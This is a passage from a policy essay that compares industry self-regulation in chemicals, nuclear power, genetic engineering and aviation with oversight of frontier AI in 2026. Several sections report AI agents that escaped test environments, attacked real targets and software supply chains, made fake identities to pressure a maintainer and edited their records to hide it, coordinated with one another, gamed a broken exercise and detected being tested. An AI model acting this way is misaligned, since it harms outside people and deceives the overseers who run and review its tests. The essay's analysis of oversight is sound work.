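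Every member had to adopt over 100 management practices, most of which didn't specify the results required. For example, a company promised "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, and King and Lenox point out that it could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so by the time of the study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains the weak enforcement, since it often limits how far rivals can penalise one another.

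King and Lenox could measure the effect because US law had made factories report their toxic releases since 1987. They used reports up to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 to 160 of the companies were members, but they owned about a third of the plants. The smaller the spill the government treats as an emergency, the more weight King and Lenox gave the chemical. The limit is one pound for a poison such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant on the difference between its actual and predicted emissions.

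Members of the programme started out polluting more than comparable companies and did not improve any faster. In the simplest comparison, they improved more slowly. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so they are cautious about saying that the programme did harm. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts that its membership had not caused. After 1990, progress sped up mainly among non-members, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to them.

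The members might have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found a worse result, using data up to 2001 and adjusting for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of progress.

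Responsible Care may have worked better against accidents. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites research that found fewer accidents at members' plants between 1988 and 2001. Depending on the method, the estimated reduction was about three accidents a year per 100 plants or only 0.7. Li and her co-authors found no significant difference between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up. They suggest that safety rules are in every plant's own interest. An explosion can destroy a company's own equipment and kill its staff, whereas fumes mostly harm people outside the plant.

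From 1996, the association had people from other member companies review each member's management systems, but these reviewers did not check for breaches of the law. Li and colleagues describe how a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, tested the programme in 1992 by telephoning 192 plants with nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public. Fewer than 20 plants answered them all. When the group tried again in 1998, after the peer reviews had begun, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

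In 2002 the association decided that independent auditors would have to certify every member, starting in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, the final analysis by Li and her co-authors, covers 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no significant effect on accidents. Their earlier version cites preliminary evidence that members' pollution fell relative to that of other plants after the audits began. They conclude that auditors help where a programme isn't working and add little where it already is. That is plausible, though the evidence on pollution is thin.

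### Reactor owners inspect one another

US reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that ran a reactor joined and promised to open its plants to INPO's inspectors and to aim higher than the law required. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept all its powers, so INPO supplemented binding rules.

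The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates nuclear plants using teams that include engineers on loan from other plants. The teams spend about two weeks on site watching people work, and INPO then gives the plant an unpublished rating. The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed more than 100 people for *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book on INPO, which describes how chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. Criticism from people who run the same kind of reactor is much harder for a chief executive to dismiss than criticism from a regulator, who can be written off as a bureaucrat.

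Rees's title refers to the owners' belief that another serious accident anywhere could finish the whole industry. Owners also share liability for accidents. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own liability policy covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. The current maximum is more than $150 million per reactor. If all of the roughly 95 US reactors were equally likely to have such an accident, the owner of a single reactor would, on average, have to contribute to about 94 accidents elsewhere for every accident of its own. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO, adds that a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get.

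Embarrassment and insurance were not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC found that operators there had been sleeping on duty, and shut the plant. INPO then told the owner that its senior management was at fault, and within months the president had resigned and the chairman had announced his early retirement. King and Lenox report that Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and note that INPO twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant.

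The plants became much more reliable. In 1980 a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, which is most of a year. By 1990 it had fewer than two, and many reactors now go a whole year without one. The plants' output rose from about 56 per cent of the maximum in 1980 to about 90 per cent by the early 2000s.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every owner joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and owners earn more when a reactor keeps running. Rees makes a good case from his interviews that INPO mattered, but nobody has tested it the way King and Lenox tested Responsible Care.

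INPO and the NRC together still missed problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, counted 14 special inspections that the NRC launched after troubling events and safety problems in 2010. The worst lapse came at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977. In late 2001 NRC inspectors were worried enough about corrosion there to prepare an order to shut the plant down. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports that the NRC's own inspector general found that senior officials held the order back, partly to protect the plant's finances. In February 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor vessel's steel.

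The warning from Davis-Besse's first incident, in 1977, never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. INPO now collects reports of unusual events from every plant, sends the important ones to all the others with recommendations, and checks at its next inspection whether each plant has acted. Nobody has to foresee the first event of a new kind, but the system is meant to ensure that operators at other plants are prepared for the next one.

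### The pause in genetic engineering

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that somebody might put a gene from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, and that the bacterium might escape the laboratory. Nobody had been hurt, and some of the signatories wanted to do these experiments themselves.

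As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the voluntary pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. For the riskier experiments, they wanted sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments.

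The scientists regulated themselves for less than two years. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his NIH funding after he tried an unapproved gene treatment on two patients abroad in 1980. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although most said they would follow them.

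The Asilomar conference is the best precedent for acting on a danger before it has harmed anyone. It is weaker evidence that experts can identify the right danger. The escapes of engineered bacteria that scientists worried about did not happen, perhaps because the precautions helped, or perhaps because there was little to prevent. NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years, as experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria were safer than people had feared. The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

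Berg's colleagues had some advantages that AI developers lack. Their voluntary pause lasted only about seven months. Rivals were competing for discoveries and prizes, but no company had yet built a business on the technique. A single public funder could also make a recommendation a condition of employment for most people in the field.

### Boeing checks the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot employ enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets the manufacturer's own engineers certify much of the work. The standards are binding, so this arrangement is stronger than a voluntary commitment. Such delegation often works. US airlines flew for almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, mostly in aircraft that manufacturers had helped to certify.

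Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which could push the nose up in some conditions, so it added software called MCAS that moved the tail to bring the nose down. The original version acted only when two kinds of sensor agreed, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. The new version could move the tail by 2.5 degrees, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

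Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds. It tested this in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. On the two flights that crashed, the control column shook, the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and the nose kept going down. The Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash the following March killed 157.

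The interaction between the sensor, the software and the alarms was the kind Perrow described, but the accident was still foreseeable. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and found the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether one sensor's failure could trigger MCAS. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on some of these concerns.

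They had little encouragement to do so. Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus, and a main selling point of the MAX was that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots did need it. Anyone who drew attention to MCAS put that selling point at risk.

The penalties were large, but they came after 346 people had died. Regulators grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the US. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' representatives.

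### Does it help if somebody is watching?

A US programme lets companies avoid most penalties for breaching environmental law if they find, report and correct the breaches themselves. Companies that use it also promise to keep policing themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel followed industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which ones kept that promise.

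Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were inspecting them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because companies in trouble make promises too readily. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were also less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky reports Short's view that activists can also do some of the monitoring.

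Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) summarises research which found that plants that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal toxic releases, but only if their past records were clean. Self-policing therefore does least for companies with poor records, which have the most need to improve. The research also found that regulators inspected plants less once the plants had made this commitment. Rewarding a promise with less inspection may remove one of the company's reasons to keep it.

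### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) lists three features that effective programmes tend to share: outsiders who can put pressure on members, impartial checks on those members, and a forum for changing the rules. The four cases broadly support the first two, and suggest that competition and public measurements also matter.

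| | Responsible Care before 2005 | Nuclear operators | Genetic engineers, 1974–76 | Boeing 737 MAX | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked? | The company, later its peers | Other plants' engineers and the NRC | Colleagues, then the funder | Largely Boeing's own staff | The company, and outsiders it invites |
| Cost of falling short | Almost none | Insurance, careers, a shutdown | Loss of grants | Huge, but only after the crashes | Mostly reputation |
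| Competition | Strong | Weak at first | For discoveries, not yet for customers | Very strong | Very strong |
| What could outsiders measure? | Toxic releases | Shutdowns, output, reported events | Very little | Crashes | Few comparable figures |

AI developers have only just started to allow outside checks. METR's investigators at OpenAI saw a great deal, but OpenAI set their scope. The auditors due under the White House accord are a real advance, but like Responsible Care's certifiers, they may not ask whether a company has the right controls. INPO's teams know what a well-run reactor looks like because they have seen dozens, but nobody yet has comparable experience with well-run AI laboratories.

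Developers have also faced few consequences so far for falling short, and Anthropic's incidents did not prevent its record share sale. No insurance scheme makes one developer pay for another's accident. Politicians might still respond to one company's disaster by restricting all developers, and some of the calls for a common slowdown probably reflect that worry. But chemical companies had the same worry after Bhopal, and members of their industry's voluntary program still didn't clean up faster than other companies.

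Competition is the hardest condition to judge. US electricity companies in 1980 mostly had regional monopolies, so their engineers could share safety ideas with other plants without losing customers. This seems to explain much of INPO's success. Yet the economist Catherine Hausman, in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), found no evidence that safety worsened when many reactors passed to companies that sold power in open markets. By then INPO's habits were 20 years old, and companies lost money when a reactor shut down unexpectedly. AI developers would have to build such habits while competing with each other, and an unsafe model may still sell well. As in the repeated game, inspectors would have to catch breaches quickly.

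King and Lenox also warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. They could show that Responsible Care wasn't working because the law required both members and non-members to publish the same figures. Wang and colleagues had no such figures for the White House commitments. If AI developers had to report the number of test runs and every time a model got out of a test environment, outsiders could compare signatories with other developers within a year or two.

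Such reports would also help with dangers that no standard mentions, where the other industries offer the least guidance. The scientists at Asilomar guessed at a danger that never appeared, while Boeing's engineers missed one even though some of them had already seen signs of it. INPO's exchange of reports is the most promising model because it relies little on foresight. Any developer could have read OpenAI's account of o1 and the broken hacking exercise, but nobody asked the other developers afterwards whether they had checked their own test environments.

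## Can governments see risks that developers miss?

In 2024 OpenAI reported that a model had found its way around a broken hacking exercise, but nobody made sure that other developers checked their own exercises. A government body that tests several companies' models could make sure they did, and might also notice dangers that each company overlooks in its own products. Two bodies do much of this work: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

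### What a government evaluator does

Neither body can require developers to provide a model for testing, so both depend on agreements with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's early agreements with the US body did not provide for public reporting on the tests, and that some frontier developers had no agreement at all. In May 2026 the US body, CAISI, announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Başlıca şirketler ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak*.

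Government evaluators often test versions of a model that the public never gets. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, and AISI can switch off the filters that block hacking requests. This lets evaluators see what the model could do for someone who stole it or got around the filters.

AISI tests how well AI models can hack using "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. Testers give an agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and let it work through many steps by itself. They can run the same test on models from competing companies, whereas a developer usually can't test its rivals' unreleased models.

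The evaluators' time with a model depends mostly on when the developer hands it over and when the developer wants to launch. They can report a problem to the developer, warn the rest of the government or publish their findings, but neither body has the legal power to stop a release.

### An accident at the AI Security Institute

A revealing government test went wrong in July 2026, when AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had turned off the developers' hacking filters and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 occasions, in 10 of the runs, when an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations.

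In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

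| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21 per cent of its runs. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that others could reuse, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The other five models did not misbehave, but this is also weak evidence because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs would still have about a 13 per cent chance of completing nine without misbehaving.

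AISI had also made mistakes. In a number of runs, its faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside the exercise. Some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed, so the faulty instructions don't explain everything. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it saw no clear need to say so to models trained to behave well. It is still unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

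Both developers already knew, or would soon learn, about the general problem from the break-ins they disclosed that July. The attempts to manipulate real people were new to AISI, but it isn't publicly known whether Anthropic had seen its models do this before.

AISI did find something, but in much the same way as the developers had, by running agents and discovering afterwards what they had done. The misbehaviour began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. AISI acknowledges that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. It also points out that such settings were common practice in frontier testing. This is a problem because a government evaluator that uses the industry's methods will also have its blind spots.

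AISI did respond faster than OpenAI. General security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI had not linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until a week after the attack ended.

In September AISI published results on similar behaviour in a full simulation, where no real organisation could be harmed. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its hacking filters off, completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack tampers with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for one, and the targets were outside the exercise.

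OpenAI already knew that its agents could exceed their instructions. AISI measured how often this happened and found that the newer model did it more than four times as often as the older one. That is useful because a developer can easily treat one incident as a fluke. But AISI published the result 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have seen it sooner, but outsiders could not use it to question the decision before the release began.

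### Thirty days before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set out to give the US government an earlier look. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
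2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer together choose the partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or clearance in advance.

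The definition depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that flattered its users or gave dangerous medical advice unless that model was also good at hacking. The 30-day period also depends on a planned release, so it would never have begun for the research model in the Hugging Face breach.

The Congressional Research Service adds that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short. AFP's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) cites an Axios report that the review applies only to closed models, which developers keep under tight control. Yet early testing matters most for open models, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

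The order also set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can share information about software flaws that AI finds and coordinate the repairs. This resembles the exchange of reports among nuclear plants, but it covers only faults in ordinary software, so a developer whose agents had escaped from a test would need another way to warn its competitors.

### Do US officials now approve releases?

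Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and Fable is meant for the general public, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations, and soon afterwards the government lifted the restrictions on Fable.

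OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but at the Trump administration's request it began with a small group. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers the administration had approved could use GPT-5.6 Sol. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) describes a memo, obtained by The Information, in which Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked the government "picking the customers".

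Axios reported that the Commerce Department approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 after more government testing, according to Dawn's *OpenAI to unveil GPT-5.6 on Thursday after delaying launch*. OpenAI scheduled the launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Later that month, CNBC reported that officials were also deciding who got early access to future models, a choice the companies had previously made. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of that story, a White House official denies that the administration approves private companies' releases.

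The denial is hard to reconcile with what happened to GPT-5.6. Two think tanks with very different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the arrangement a de facto involuntary licensing regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

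Just Security, a law and policy journal, had argued in June that the courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. That may be right, but a company has to sue before a court can help it. OpenAI accepted a 13-day delay rather than sue the government that had just taken a competitor's product off the market.

The evidence is thinner for the end of the year. The administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished a month later, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had access to it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress piece, so the two sources are not independent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*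 attributes Anthropic's November pause in the general release of new advanced models to the company's own decision. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, from 3 December, quotes a White House statement that concerns auditors and internal controls and does not mention approving releases.

US officials in effect approved at least one major release in the summer of 2026, and they can probably still delay one they dislike. But there is no good public evidence that every frontier model needed their permission by December.

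Approval also does not mean that officials have seen what could go wrong. On 11 July, two days after the scheduled launch of GPT-5.6, agents in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model began breaking into Hugging Face. The government had asked for the delay because of the model's hacking ability, so it may have judged that ability quite accurately. But the harm came from how OpenAI ran the test, which a review of the model alone would be unlikely to examine.

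### What governments know and what they lack

A government's biggest advantage over developers is its secret knowledge. The NSA knows things about foreign hackers and weak points in national systems that no AI company does, so it may recognise the danger in a result that a developer thinks is harmless. It can also combine reports from several companies. When AI companies privately told the NSA about their discoveries in the autumn of 2026, the agency could compare them with one another and with its own encryption research before calling for upgrades.

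Evaluators also have no product to sell, and AISI staff don't lose bonuses if a launch is delayed. But governments have interests of their own. Three days after the June order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The US government is therefore a customer for the systems it reviews, and it also wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

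The government's money and staff are harder to judge from outside. The June order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the next financial year. Private testers may be no better equipped to do the work. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants to make government review compulsory, argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it.

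Developers can also test on a much larger scale than governments. AISI made 122 runs, whereas OpenAI had about 1,200 agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. AISI saw a few agents reuse one another's accounts, but it could not have seen hundreds of them organise an attack. Evaluators who receive a finished model shortly before its release also miss what happened during training, when OpenAI's agents were already leaving notes for one another.

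Politics is the most serious weakness in the American arrangement. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the company's work for the military when it ordered restrictions on the company's best models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate, but warns that secret rules could let an administration give its own party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other party. Even if officials never do this, people who suspect the government of holding a grudge may dismiss a correct warning from it.

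Secrecy makes this worse. A government has good reasons to keep its hacking tests classified, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It could still publish which models it reviewed, how long each review took and what it asked the developer to change. AISI's account of its own mistakes shows that an evaluator can disclose a lot without giving attackers instructions.

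### Experts have expected AI to improve too slowly

Governments can also ask experts what they expect to happen. Bengio and colleagues drew on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, participants estimated when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent and AI specialists put it at 8.6 per cent, but it happened in July 2025.

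One surprise doesn't discredit a forecaster, because events with an 8.6 per cent chance should happen about one time in 12. But the institute found a similar error on a more dangerous subject. For a study published in 2025, it asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but a model had done it by the time the study appeared. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent test results suggested the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

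In all three cases, progress was faster than the experts expected. The specialists did better than the superforecasters on the mathematics question, but both groups thought the result unlikely. A government that times its safeguards to expert forecasts may therefore be several years late.

These forecasts concern test scores, so predictions of harm may not have the same bias. Models can do well on a virology test long before anyone uses them to make a weapon, if anyone ever does. Panels also answer only the questions that someone thinks to ask. They might help a government guess when agents will be able to break into a well-defended network, but they are less likely to suggest that agents will do so to find out how a test is marked.

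### Acting before the evidence is in

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but he worried mainly that the technology would become entrenched, and here the rules may too. The 2026 edition of the report finds growing real-world evidence for several risks, including the use of AI in cyberattacks. It also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, so some of the evidence policymakers most want may come only after a model is in use. It does not recommend any particular policy.

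In the summer of 2026, restrictions on Fable 5 kept users from the model for nearly three weeks. They may have been unnecessary, and the government has not published evidence that would show whether they prevented anything. AISI was too permissive that summer when it left internet access open because earlier models had not abused it. It changed its mind only after an agent had tried to deceive real people.

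Acting early is less risky when the measure is temporary. A 30-day review that ends automatically can't become entrenched as a permanent ban can. The forecasting record is a reason to start such reviews sooner than most experts would think necessary. If a month's delay costs £100 million in total and the harm would cost £10 billion, the delay is worthwhile when the review has more than a 1 per cent chance of preventing the harm. A thorough review might easily have that chance for a harm it was designed to look for. For a harm outside its scope, the chance may be close to zero, and extending the review to 60 days would do little but double the cost.

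## Are binding rules better when the harm cannot be foreseen?

The clearest advantage of a binding rule is that companies face penalties for breaking it. This helps with harms that companies foresee but ignore. For unforeseen harms, it helps only if the rule still works when lawmakers failed to predict what would happen. Even before a government can review a model, someone has to write down what the reviewers should look for, and lawmakers may be no better than developers at predicting that.

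### The case for self-commitment

The people who build a model know more about it than any official does. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, two American scholars of regulation, argued in 2003 that when officials can neither tell a company which precautions to take nor easily measure the results, they may do best to let the company choose. But Coglianese and Lazer had in mind laws that require each company to study its own dangers, write a plan and follow it, as American meat plants must do to prevent contamination. On this view, developers' greater knowledge is a good reason to let them write their own plans, but not to make those plans voluntary.

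Outsiders, including regulators, may become unable to judge the most advanced AI systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI and rates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as strong on accountability. The FDA sees a maker's evidence before it authorises a medical device and can recall the device later. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. None of them used generative AI, and FDA reviewers could still judge how most of them performed. But frontier models can detect when they are being tested, and Rost thinks that even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve this.

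The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost accepts that six cases can't show whether oversight weakens because the AI is more capable or because the institutions are worse. A model that recognises a test can also mislead its own developer, so this problem gives little reason to trust developers alone.

Companies can revise a promise in weeks. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between January and July 2026, whereas the EU took over three years to turn a proposed AI Act into law. A three-year process is too slow when agents do something new in May and repeat it on a much larger scale in July. But companies can also use revisions to weaken their promises, as Anthropic did when it used one of those five to drop its promise to pause.

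A statute can keep much of the speed by leaving details to a regulator. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year.

Wang and colleagues also point out that a company can follow one voluntary practice in every country. The Republican Erin Houchin has a similar concern about differing laws within the United States, and in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* she warns against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". But a law can also change what companies do abroad if it covers a big enough market. The EU's duties apply to any company that offers a model there, and few developers would train a separate European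 model to avoid them. Voluntary commitments bind only the companies that make them, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments.

Karnofsky argued that companies could try out different safeguards and governments could then write the ones that worked into law. This has partly happened. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. It grew out of a June draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers at DLA Piper who think that draft drew on frontier-model laws developed in California, New York and Illinois.

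But lawmakers also copied the gaps in the voluntary commitments. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. That definition excludes harm that nobody could foresee, whatever its size, and harm that affects millions of people a little at a time, as leaded petrol did.

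An early rule can also lock in a wrong guess, which is half of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Newsom gave this reason for vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill aimed at the most expensive models, in September 2024. He warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers models based on the computing power used to train them.

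The FRONTIER Act, for example, contains a guess that could be hard to correct. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the Commerce official could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the new model could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it.

### The case against it

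Critics of voluntary commitments rely mostly on the companies' record. On 16 September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition asked for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. It described the companies' recent promises of transparency as a step forward, but said they will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

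METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports this, because OpenAI decided that the investigators would not examine the company's own response. The letter's broader claim, that companies have broken the public's trust "time and again", is harder to assess because the signatories do not separate broken promises from harms that no promise covered. Several of the failures of 2025 and 2026 were not covered by any promise.

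Supporters of new laws also cite the breach. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers treat it as evidence that safety planning cannot rely solely on voluntary commitments. The breach is good evidence that OpenAI's own precautions failed, but showing that a law would have done better means identifying a specific law and checking what it would have required.

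### Lawmakers guess wrong too

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, classified AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed heavy duties on a longer list of high-risk ones, such as sorting job applications. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and the draft had no rules specifically for such models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier.

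EU governments and the European Parliament added such rules over about the next two and a half years, with much more urgency after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The delay helped in this case, because a law passed within a year of the proposal would have had a major gap almost as soon as it took effect.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a smaller gap, but in a more awkward place. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. A statement from Lieu's office says that reports and preserved records would help people learn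 from failures.

However, the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover a similar incident, and adds that one of the models was not available outside OpenAI.

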